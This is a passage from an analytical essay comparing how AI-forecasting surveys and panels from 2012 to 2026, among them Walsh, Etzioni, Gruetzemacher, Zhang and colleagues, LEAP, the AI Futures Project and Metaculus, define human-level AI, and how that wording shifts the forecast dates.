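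It would also help to ask some people for both dates, in random order, and then point out that machines able to do every task could do every occupation. Those who gave HLMI the earlier date would have to revise one date or explain why they disagree. If most of them moved HLMI later, that would mean they had thought less carefully about the HLMI date, which is the more widely reported of the two.

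AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical so that it can track changes between rounds, and new questions would break that continuity. But the 2023 sample was large enough to give most respondents the old questions and a few hundred the new ones.

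## Surveys of 2016 to 2019 that reused or rewrote the definitions

AI Impacts kept its two definitions fixed, but other researchers ran their own surveys and chose their own wording. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, used Müller and Bostrom's definition almost unchanged. The other surveys changed the share of work machines must do, the human they are compared with, or the whole milestone. None of the surveys randomly assigned definitions, so their results are weaker evidence of how wording affects forecasts than the gap between HLMI and FAOL. But Walsh's survey helps show how ordinary AI researchers would have dated "most human professions", a wording the 2016 team never tested.

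### The old wording with a new sample

Walsh distrusted the 2012–2013 forecasts because so many of them came from AGI researchers, and he expected other experts to be more cautious. In early 2017 he used the old definition to survey 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. The table compares the medians from *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* with those of the earlier surveys.

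| Who answered | Definition | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2017 | Most professions | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts, 2017 | Most professions | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| News readers, 2017 | Most professions | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Four groups, 2012–2013 | Most professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Machine-learning researchers asked for years, 2016 | Every task | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |

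Walsh's AI experts put the 50 percent date for practically the same milestone 21 years later than the 2012–2013 respondents had. Changing the sample can therefore move the date by two decades, more than the difference between the dates from the 2012–2013 poll and the 2016 survey.

Grace and colleagues discussed Walsh's results in their paper, calling his question "almost identical to ours" and taking the similar dates as a sign that their findings would hold for experts outside machine learning. But they had also described their definition as more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which Walsh used, and expected easier definitions to produce earlier dates.

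Walsh's experts expected to wait about as long for their milestone as machine-learning researchers expected to wait for "every task" in the 2016 survey. If "every task" is a much harder milestone, Walsh's experts must be more cautious than machine-learning researchers, and the 2016 findings would not carry over to them. If the two groups think alike, the extra requirements in the 2016 definition added almost nothing to the forecast.

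The simpler reading is that the groups think alike and the wording hardly mattered. The medians are close at all three levels, including 90 percent, where the word "every" should have caused the longest delay. Many researchers may have a rough date in mind for "human-level AI" and give it for any similar definition. But two features of Walsh's questionnaire make this less certain. His last dated option was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so the medians of 2109 and 2118 depend on the year he assigned to an open-ended answer. He also asked about HLMI last, after respondents had judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. Judging so many jobs may have pushed their dates later and hidden the effect of an easier definition, although it did not make the news readers cautious, who saw the same 70 occupations and gave 2039.

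### Superintelligence and the AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the same doubts about the 2012–2013 sample. In March 2016 he wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title for distinguished researchers, and 80 replied. His only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" He used Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The Fellows had four possible answers, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the results:

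- in the next 10 years: 0 percent
- in the next 10–25 years: 7.5 percent
- in more than 25 years: 67.5 percent
- never: 25 percent

Etzioni asked about a different event from Müller and Bostrom, although he presented these answers as a correction to Bostrom. He compared machines with the best person in each field, while they had used a typical person. Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2050, and then only a 50 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human within another 30 years. Anyone with those views would have answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question.

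Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made much the same objection later that year in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the Fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years", and he complained that Etzioni had misconstrued his answer as a lack of concern about the risks. He and Dafoe pointed out that the headline could just as well have said that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would also have been an exaggeration, but it shows how little the categories reveal, since a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2300.

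The "never" answers are more informative. A quarter of the Fellows chose that option, compared with 7 of the 170 answers about the 50 percent date for HLMI in 2012–2013 and 28 of 170 about the 90 percent date. Etzioni didn't mention a probability, so it is unclear which comparison is better. The Fellows' share is higher than both, which could be because the milestone was harder or because the group was more sceptical. Walsh treated Etzioni's question as one about a 90 percent chance of HLMI and found similar results, but he warned against concluding much from this.

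### Percentages of paid tasks

Of these surveys, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) did the most to separate the parts of a definition. In the summer of 2018, the researchers approached people at random at three AI conferences, and 164 completed the survey. The questions avoided every familiar name for the goal, including AGI, and used "human tasks", meaning all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do. Respondents estimated when it would be feasible for AI to do 50, 90 and 99 percent of these tasks at or above the level of a typical human.

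Respondents answered twice for each of the two higher thresholds. One version allowed a collection of narrow systems to share the tasks, and the other required a single, broadly capable system. The table gives the median number of years from 2018 and the number of people whose answer counted as "never" because it was over 5,000 years.

| Share of tasks | Systems | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | "Never" |
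|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 5 |
| 90% | Many narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 | 6 |
| 90% | One broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 8 |
| 99% | Many narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 | 15 |
| 99% | One broad | 30 | 50 | 100 | 15 |

Raising the share of tasks from 50 to 90 percent added 15 years to the median wait, and raising it to 99 percent added another 25. Requiring a single system made less difference. It added seven and a half years at the 90 percent threshold and nothing at 99 percent, although the gap there was six years in fitted curves. Few of these respondents seem to have shared Bishop's doubt that a single machine could do so much.

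Because the same people answered all five questions, a change of sample can't explain the differences. But the questions went from easiest to hardest. Someone who had just written "25 years" for 90 percent of tasks would naturally write a bigger number for 99 percent, and 50 is an obvious choice. The order may have exaggerated the gaps, or it may have made people think about the hardest tasks, which they would otherwise have ignored.

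A comparison with 2016 supports the second possibility. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a median date of 2068 for 99 percent of paid tasks, at the level of a typical human and at any price. The machine-learning researchers who had given years in 2016 gave an earlier date, 2056, for a harder milestone: *every* task, done better and more cheaply than human workers. Gruetzemacher's sample is unlikely to have been more cautious, since 45 of its 164 respondents came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees gave earlier dates than the others. It seems more likely that people who see 50, 90 and 99 percent in turn realize how much is left to do after 90, while people who see only "every task" think of something closer to "most".

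Respondents also estimated the share of tasks that AI could feasibly do at particular times. The medians were 21.5 percent in 2018, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. On a straight line between these figures, AI would reach half of all tasks in seven and a half years, a little sooner than the ten years respondents gave when asked directly. Although the medians roughly agree, individual estimates of the share ranged from almost no tasks to almost all of them.

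Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020) published the results in a journal as *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, replacing "transformative AI" in the title with "extreme labor displacement". The new title makes the subject clearer, but it also suggests that the survey asked when AI would be adopted, whereas respondents had estimated when it would be feasible.

### The median human and the American public

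In the summer of 2018, Zhang and Dafoe, two members of the 2016 survey team, tried a new definition on 2,000 American adults. Their survey, published in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), asked about machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human (today)". They told respondents to include tasks such as asking the common-sense questions a travel agent would ask, but to leave out tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, such as jury service. OpenAI's charter, published two months earlier, had defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". "Most" is a lower threshold than "almost all", and the charter doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform.

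The word "today" fixes the list of professions, which Rolf Pfeifer worried in the 2012–2013 poll would keep changing. It also fixes the skill of the comparison human. But "the median human" has the same flaw as "a typical human", because neither can do specialist work such as landing an airliner.

The median respondent gave a 54 percent chance by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. With the 2016 team's method of averaging, the public gave a 50 percent chance by 2026. The 54 percent figure is imprecise because Zhang and Dafoe sorted the likelihoods into bands, such as 40 to 60 percent, and assigned the overall average, 54 percent, to the 13 percent of people who said they didn't know. Those people fell in the middle of the ranking, so the reported median is their assigned value. Among people who gave a likelihood, the median was in the 40 to 60 percent band.

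Zhang and Dafoe doubted that their definition explained why the public's dates were so much earlier than the experts'. Their reasons included the size of the gap and a 2017 pilot on a different sample of Americans, which also produced early dates. They said the pilot had used the 2016 survey's definition, but the wording they print from it is about AI "with the intelligence of an average human being" and mentions neither cost nor the ability to do every task. The pilot therefore tested a vaguer definition than the 2016 survey's.

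Walsh's survey supports their conclusion better, because his news readers and AI experts saw identical wording and still gave dates 22 years apart for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI.

### More than 90 percent of tasks

Zhang and Dafoe then joined a larger team that surveyed AI researchers in late 2019. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), the team wrote to everyone who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018 and recontacted all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. It gave the two groups different definitions of human-level AI.

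For new respondents, the milestone was reached when machines could "collectively" do almost all economically relevant tasks (more than 90 percent) better than "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". A note identified the tasks as those in O\*NET, a large database of the work involved in current American occupations. The definition kept the instruction to ignore tasks like jury service. The recontacted researchers received the 2016 wording.

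The definition for new respondents is more exact than any earlier survey's. "Paid to do that task" solves the airliner problem, because the machine now has to beat a median pilot. "Collectively" allows many systems to count together, and O\*NET supplies a list of tasks to check. The definition no longer mentions price, so a machine that costs ten times a worker's wages would count. It also treats all tasks on the list alike, however many hours people spend on them.

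The 289 new respondents who dated this milestone gave it a 50 percent chance by 2060. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 when they reanalysed the 2016 answers with the same method. An apparently much easier definition had again produced almost the same date, but opinion might have changed in the three years between the surveys. The recontacted researchers' answers provided a check on this.

Of those 352 people, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable forecasts from 2016. Their 50 percent date for "every task" moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant overall. If the shift were real, it would mean that researchers had become more pessimistic and that the easier definition had hidden this among the new respondents. The forecasts also moved in opposite directions depending on the framing. Among the 22 people with the fixed-years framing, the median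 chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22 to 10 percent. Among the 27 with the fixed-probabilities framing, the median wait fell from 47 years to 40, which moved the calendar date slightly earlier.

The difference in definitions may explain only part of the 16 years between the two 2019 dates, 2060 for more than 90 percent of tasks and 2076 for every task, because the two groups of respondents were not random halves of one population. About 39 percent of the new respondents had studied as undergraduates in Asia, compared with 14 percent of the people who replied from the 2016 survey, and researchers with Asian degrees tend to give earlier dates. A sample of 49 people is too small to show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

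The 2019 forecast is also surprisingly late compared with the 2018 one. Gruetzemacher's respondents expected a group of narrow systems to handle 90 percent of paid tasks in 25 years, while the 2019 respondents expected nearly the same thing to take about 41 years. The samples differed, and half of the 2019 respondents were given the fixed-years framing, which produces later dates. The neighbouring questions may also have contributed, since the 2018 survey included 90 percent as a step towards 99 percent, while the 2019 survey used it as the full definition of "human-level machine intelligence".

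For narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, the 2016 survey asked when each would be feasible. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when somebody would have "achieved and made public" the result, which is easier to check and can't happen before it is feasible. If opinion had stayed the same, the dates should therefore have moved later. They moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones, and the bestseller went from 2059 to 2034. The new wording can't explain the earlier dates, although the statistical tests gave mixed results.

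### What the H stands for

Müller and Bostrom had avoided the phrase "human-level", but it reappeared in later work, first in Bostrom's own book. Dafoe and Russell also called the 2012–2013 milestone "human-level machine intelligence" in their reply to Etzioni. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe called their milestone "high-level" but added in a footnote that many people would consider it human-level. The 2019 team used "human-level" for their new definition and "high-level" for the one from 2016, and abbreviated both as HLMI.

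| Definition | The H | Share of work | Comparison human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013; Walsh, 2017 | High | Most professions | A typical human |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | High | Every task | Human workers |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | High | Almost all economically relevant tasks | The median human |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, new respondents | Human | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median human paid to do the task |

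Whether the H in HLMI stands for "high-level" or "human-level" doesn't indicate how strict the definition is. In the table, "high-level" covers both the loosest definition and the strictest, and "human-level" is somewhere between them. This makes it easy to combine forecast dates that rest on different definitions. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the timing of HLMI or AGI and summarized the range of their results, but mentioned only in a footnote that the definitions varied. The name may also affect the answers, since some experts had objected to "human-level" as meaningless, but no survey has tested the two names with the same definition.

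### Ninety percent of tasks is not 90 percent of occupations

The definitions in the table also use different units, which can make a large difference. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, each made up of ten equal tasks. If machines have mastered nine tasks in every occupation, they can do 90 of the 100 tasks but can't do any occupation completely. If they have instead mastered all ten tasks in nine occupations and none in the tenth, they can still do 90 tasks, but they can take over nine occupations completely.

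| Threshold | Nine tasks in every occupation | Every task in nine occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Met | Met |
| More than 90% of tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Missed by one task | Missed by one task |
| Most occupations, each done completely | Not met: none of ten | Met: nine of ten |
| Every task, or all occupations | Not met | Not met |

In the first economy, machines would meet the 2019 definition once they could do one more task, even though they could fully do only one occupation in ten. Whether they would meet the 2012–2013 definition depends on what it means to "carry out" a profession. A lenient respondent might accept a machine that does nine-tenths of a surgeon's work, while a strict one would require all of it.

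If an occupation counts only when machines can do all of it, "most occupations" means six of these ten. Machines could reach that threshold by mastering as few as 60 tasks, if those tasks made up six whole occupations. They could also master 95 tasks and still fall short, if five occupations each had one task left. Respondents in 2018 predicted that AI would be able to do 60 percent of tasks in about ten years and between 90 and 99 percent in 25 to 50 years. Two people could therefore agree about machines' progress on individual tasks and still give dates for "most occupations" that are decades apart, because one expects automation to finish some jobs early and the other expects it to leave a small part of every job undone.

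Neither unit measures how many people would lose their jobs. In the first economy, if all tasks take equal time, the tasks left over from ten people's jobs add up to one full-time job. An employer who could give them all to one person might need only a tenth of the staff, even though machines could not fully do any occupation. But if the remaining task is noticing when something has gone wrong, someone may have to be there all day, and the employer would save much less.

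## Forecasting panels of 2025 and 2026 and their resolution rules

Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly and score their answers once the outcomes are known, so each question should come with a resolution rule, a stated procedure for deciding whether the event has happened. The milestone in a one-off survey can be a little vague, because nobody will have to decide later whether it has arrived.

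The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Superforecasters, so named for their accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, answer the same questions.

### What a panel adds

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveying the same people over time may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. When Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2019, they could match only 49 people to their forecasts from 2016. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The question was about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8,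 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

A change of sample can't explain that rise. But 15 percent of participants raised their answers by more than one level and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one, so many of the larger changes cancelled out in the averages.

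Forecasts are easiest to score when someone already publishes the relevant number. In the spring 2026 wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, panelists forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

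In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his or her own forecasts as a LEAP panelist. One was that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September. Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI this way, because no benchmark measures AGI.

### The LEAP definition clause by clause

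LEAP's AGI question, from the same spring wave, combines a detailed definition with a vote. The definition requires "a commercially available AI system" that meets a performance condition and a cost condition. The table compares its clauses with the 2016 definition of HLMI, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| LEAP, 2026 | 2016 survey | Effect |
|---|---|---|
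| One AI system | "Machines", however many | Tighter |
| Commercially available | Feasible | Tighter |
| Outperforms the 90th-percentile professional | Better than "human workers" | Clearer; tighter if respondents had pictured an average worker |
| Every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors | All work, physical work included | Looser |
| At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation | "Every task" | Much looser |
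| Human performance as of 2025 | No date | Looser if workers improve |
| Inference cost up to five times that of human labor | "More cheaply" | Looser |

Commercial availability is a stricter test than feasibility but a looser one than adoption. A company must have built the system and put it on sale, but no employer has to buy it. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own use wouldn't count. The word "system" suggests a single machine, as in the 2012–2013 poll, though a bundle of narrow programs sold as one product would still qualify.

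The 90th-percentile professional is the most exact human benchmark in any of these definitions. Like the 2019 survey's median paid worker, it avoids the old problem of the "typical human", but it sets a higher standard than the median. Dating the standard to 2025 keeps it from rising as people get better tools. The date doesn't fully resolve Richard Sutton's complaint about "un-augmented" humans, since many professionals were already using AI at work in 2025.

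Leaving out physical work may have changed the forecast very little, since the skilled trades weren't among the five kinds of work that the 2023 respondents most often expected to be automated last. The word "primarily" also leaves some cases unclear. Surgery, for example, requires both manual skill and years of judgment, so panelists had to guess whether surgeons were on the list.

LEAP's 90 percent threshold applies within every occupation, whereas the 2019 survey's "more than 90%" applied to all work pooled together. In the earlier example of an economy with ten occupations of ten equal tasks each, if all the work is non-physical, machines that have mastered nine tasks in every occupation meet the LEAP threshold, but machines that have mastered every task in nine occupations and none in the tenth do not. A single occupation that is hard to automate can therefore delay the LEAP date, just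 as a single hard task could delay the 2016 date.

Inference cost is the cost of running a finished model. If an hour of a lawyer's work costs $100, the clause allows the system to cost up to $500 for the same work. Few employers would pay five times as much, so AGI in this sense could exist for a while without replacing many people. The clause still rules out the ten-billion-dollar machine that AI Impacts imagined.

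A footnote to the words "AGI timelines" in the institute's post gives a second definition of the milestone: the first year when a commercial system beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This version compares machines with the best person instead of the 90th percentile, and it drops the price and the requirement to cover every occupation. The post doesn't reconcile the two definitions. Panelists are more likely to have read the detailed criteria in the body, but only the full question text could confirm this, and their answers might have been different under the footnote's standard.

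### An 80 percent chance, and then 2050

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

These years aren't directly comparable with the 50 percent dates from earlier surveys, because they assume the agreement eventually comes. With an 80 percent chance that it ever comes, and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40 percent. For the overall chance to reach 50 percent, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 percent. Linear interpolation between the experts' figures puts that at about 2057. This estimate is rough, because medians of separate answers don't combine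 exactly.

By that reckoning, the LEAP experts expect to wait longer than the AI researchers of 2023, who gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, even though most of LEAP's clauses are looser and AI had improved a great deal since then. The panel includes economists and others who may be more cautious than machine-learning researchers. LEAP's definition also draws attention to every occupation, and in the AI Impacts surveys, people who thought about occupations gave much later dates than people who thought about tasks. The vote may also have made the forecast somewhat later.

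### Settling the question by a vote

Panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that a system meeting the criteria exists, rather than when such a system would exist. The institute uses this rule because it can't score a forecast without an answer, and in 2050 people may well disagree about whether a system outperforms nine in ten actuaries.

The main criticism of this approach arose from an earlier LEAP question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The institute's original white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, by the blogger titotal, showed that the institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. A footnote described a third question, about the probability of the panel's choice. At least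 one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its text to say that the average expert predicts that 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid".

The AGI question is clearer because it does ask for a probability. But part of the criticism still applies, since a forecast of a vote mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the voters. In titotal's example, a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely. The panelist expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90 percent of the time if progress is rapid, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. The chance of that verdict is then

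0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

A panelist who honestly answers 36 percent would therefore believe the probability is 23 percent. At high probabilities, the distortion makes the answer lower than the panelist's belief. If a panelist expects the panel to be wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction, an honest answer of 80 percent to the AGI question means they believe AGI is 87.5 percent likely.

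The effect on the date could be larger. Careful people won't agree that a system passes until somebody has tested it on hundreds of occupations, and stubborn panelists may hold out for years after that. Enthusiastic panelists might instead declare AGI too early. A forecast that runs to 2100 also depends on the panel still existing then, with members nobody has chosen yet.

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defended forecasts of the panel's opinion in a discussion with titotal. He trusts the panel as a whole more than any one expert. Even if a panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, Karger would find it useful to have that panelist predict what the others will say, because researchers can reward accurate predictions. titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable, but replied that one answer can't separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel.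 An answer of 50 percent could mean that the panelist thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel is reliable, or that they expect the panel to vote at random.

titotal's remedy was to ask for the panelist's own probability first and for the panel's likely verdict afterwards. For AGI, that would mean two dates, one for the system's arrival and one for the vote. The gap between them would show how much delay panelists expect from the voting rule, and the institute could still score the second date.

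A commenter on titotal's post raised a different worry about the 2030 question, which offered three scenarios. Even the slowest included household robots that could make a cup of coffee in some modern homes, so panelists who thought that too optimistic had no slower scenario to choose. Wozniak had doubted that any robot would manage this chore, though the robots in the scenario would still fail the coffee test because they need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance.

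### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, includes HLMI among its milestones. HLMI also appeared in a 2025 forecasting survey run by the website AI Digest. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AIs that are "better than humans at every cognitive task", and the median forecast is 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the same survey, instead quotes the 2016 definition, under which machines do every task "better and more cheaply", and adds that this seemingly includes robotics.

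The two descriptions refer to different events, since a highly capable program that had no body and was very expensive to run could meet only the first. Readers who take the date from the AI Futures Project's summary will think forecasters were predicting something easier than Epoch AI's quotation implies. The 421 participants were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less.

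This survey was a one-off, but most of its questions had resolution rules, so we can test whether to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose HLMI date to believe. So far that accuracy hasn't helped, because people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about how much those scores matter for HLMI. One question could not be resolved because its rule relied on OpenAI's own rating of the risk that its models could persuade people, a category OpenAI dropped in April 2025.

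The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have mostly concerned AI research. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* used the "superhuman coder", a system that can do the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The project later turned to the "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

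This definition relies on a choice instead of a comparison of abilities, so it doesn't need to list a programmer's tasks or specify a human for comparison. It also sets a lower standard than full automation. Suppose a company could finish six projects a month with only its engineers, ten with only its AI, and fifteen with both. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so the milestone has arrived, even though the engineers still add five projects a month. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) nevertheless describes the automated coder as "full automation of coding". No company actually has to make this choice, so an outsider would have to rely on what managers say they would do.

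In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates in August. Brendan Halstead put the chance at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

The project then shortened its forecasts sharply in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company willing to give up the world's best researchers would presumably give up its programmers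 too, so the automated coder should also arrive by then. The forecasts changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because of AI.

Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They describe such AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which makes it similar to LEAP's AGI, but the standard is higher because it requires beating top experts instead of the 90th percentile. The LEAP experts gave AGI only a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. A stricter definition can't produce an earlier date, so the wording doesn't explain this gap. The six months between the forecasts may explain some of it, and the voting rule may add a few years, but most of it is probably disagreement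 about how fast AI will improve.

### Where the Turing test survives

None of the definitions so far in this section requires a machine to pass for a person. That requirement survives on the forecasting site Metaculus, in the question "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of the text as it stood in March 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on a prediction market that copied the question, has an older version in full. A single system has to:

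- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask it
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions
- average at least 90 percent on a large set of exam-style questions across many fields
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

This criterion is a list of tasks, and much of it resembles the early definitions. The conversation comes from Turing, though it is much longer and includes pictures and sound. The model car task serves the same purpose as the coffee test, and the exam questions test some of what a college degree would. The criterion does not include jobs or wages.

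The older text also rules out a "big switch statement" by requiring the system to be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while building the car. LEAP has no such clause. The exam condition also seems to have become easier. The older version required at least 75 percent in every subject as well as the 90 percent average, but the March 2026 version requires only the average, so a system can make up for a bad subject with good ones.

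Metaculus relies less on opinion than LEAP does, but it still relies on some. Under the older text, the question resolves with a demonstration of all four abilities, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Metaculus's administrators also judge whether a Turing test was well designed. The developers' statement is the weakest route, because a company might profit from making it and someone would still have to decide whether it was credible.

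The median was September 2032 in March 2026. Later that year, Metaculus showed 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036 and about 1,900 forecasters. LEAP's experts gave a date about twenty years later for a milestone that didn't include robotics. The difference in wording may matter, since a system could pass the four tests and still do badly at most office jobs. A company might also sell a system that outperforms nearly every professional without ever testing whether it can build a model car or pass as human for two hours.

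## Working AI systems measured against the milestones

By late 2026, AI systems could do enough for people to check some of the survey wordings against them. The narrow tasks in the AI Impacts surveys are the easiest to check. Besides answering questions about HLMI or full automation of labor, respondents to each survey estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks, picked at random from a list of 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. Like the coffee test, each item describes one specific thing a machine must do.

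A task counts as feasible once a top lab could do it within a year. A public success therefore proves that the task is feasible, and it may have been feasible up to a year earlier, when the work began. The lack of a success is much weaker evidence that a task is infeasible, because labs may not have tried it.

### Eight tasks from the list

The table shows the years by which respondents thought each task had an even chance of being feasible. The dates come from the 2016 results of Grace and colleagues and the same team's 2023 survey. "By 2028" and "by 2033" mean the forecast fell within five and ten years of the 2023 survey, respectively. The verdicts in the last column are judgments, and some depend on how one reads the wording.

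| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2050 | By 2033 | Almost certainly met |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove" theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", and also generate the theorems | 2059 | 2045 | Proving: yes; the rest: unclear |
| Given a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", "solve one without more input from humans" | Not asked | 2050 | Met, unless people helped too much |
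| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2022 | By 2033 | Unclear |
| Write a "novel or short story good enough" for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | By 2033 | Unclear |
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms, from a specification and examples | 2024 | By 2033 | Met in practice, doubtful on a strict reading |
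| "Build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing", with no further human input | Not asked | By 2028 | Met |
| "Physically install the electrical wiring in a new home", from a one-sentence description | Not asked | 2040 | Probably not met |

The Putnam is a yearly contest for university students, and its problems have known solutions. AI can now solve nearly all of the FrontierMath problems, so the best students seem very unlikely to still beat it at the Putnam. FrontierMath mostly tests final answers, while Putnam graders mark whole proofs. However, AI has since produced much harder proofs than any student contest requires.

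The laundry milestone is harder to judge, although its wording is unusually exact. Robots fold clothes in company demonstrations, but a video doesn't show whether they are as fast as a shop assistant. The wording also doesn't specify which items to fold. Shop staff mostly fold new shirts and trousers, and a robot that matched them might still fail with a fitted sheet. To compare them, somebody would have to time a robot and several employees folding the same clothes.

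A novel's sales depend on promotion as well as good writing, and readers may refuse to buy a novel they know a machine wrote. "Good enough" presumably means that the book would have become a bestseller if a publisher had promoted it under a human name. The only convincing test would be to publish it that way without telling readers that a machine wrote it.

The Python item is hard to apply to current chatbots. Any of them can write quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, but under the item's conditions the system gets only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. A chatbot's training data contains the finished program many times over. The Go item has a similar limit, since the machine may train only on as many games as the best players have played. Such limits made sense in 2016, when researchers usually trained a system for one task, but they are a poor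 fit for general models trained on much of the internet.

The survey doesn't establish which milestones AI systems have already met, because the team kept every 2016 task in the later rounds whether or not it thought machines could already do it.

The ten-year forecasts made in 2016 reached their deadline in the middle of 2026. Respondents given the fixed-years framing had estimated the chance that each task would be feasible by then. According to AI Impacts, the median was 55 percent for laundry, 5 percent for the Putnam, 5 percent for publishable theorems and 1 percent for the bestseller. Each median comes from only about twenty people, and things with a 5 percent chance do sometimes happen. Still, respondents thought laundry far more likely than winning the Putnam, and the evidence is now clearer for the Putnam.

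The later rounds show a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks with their 2016 dates and found that 15 had moved later. Respondents kept pushing back their dates for many near-term tasks, including laundry, which they had expected around 2022. Their dates for the Putnam competition, proving theorems and writing a bestseller, which they had thought decades away, moved much closer.

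### The Riemann hypothesis

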